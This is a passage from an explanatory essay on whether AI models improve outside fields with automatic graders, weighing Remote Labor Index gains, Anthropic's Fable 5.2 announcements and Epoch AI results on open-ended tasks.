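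### Fields that nobody trained for

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen from 2.5% to 41.3%, although most of its projects involve design, video, audio and similar work, which no simple program can grade. This counts against the idea that models improve only where automatic graders exist, in which case gains should be large in mathematics and code and small elsewhere. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, the abstract of a conference talk, describes that pattern and cites the earlier 2.5% score as an example of slow progress.

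That rise could mean that training in mathematics and code also made models better at freelance work, or that developers trained them for such work directly. The talk proposes rewarding models for meeting a list of criteria, much as Surge did in Corecraft. Anthropic also used the Remote Labor Index to compare Fable 5.2 with its rivals, which gives developers a reason to prepare for similar projects, even though the official ones are private.

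Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model that designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in black hole physics. These are real achievements outside the usual benchmarks, but Anthropic chose which ones to announce, and a list of successes doesn't show how often the model failed at comparable tasks. Physics is also close to mathematics, in which developers train their models heavily.

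The models' weaknesses are equally ambiguous. Models did worse on Epoch AI's open-ended tasks than on its well-defined ones, possibly because skills from graded tasks carry over poorly. But open-ended work may also be harder, for people as well as models, and Hong and colleagues' scores don't separate difficulty from lack of training. Separating them would require comparing gains on work that developers trained their models for with gains on equally difficult work that they didn't, and only the developers know enough about the training to do that.
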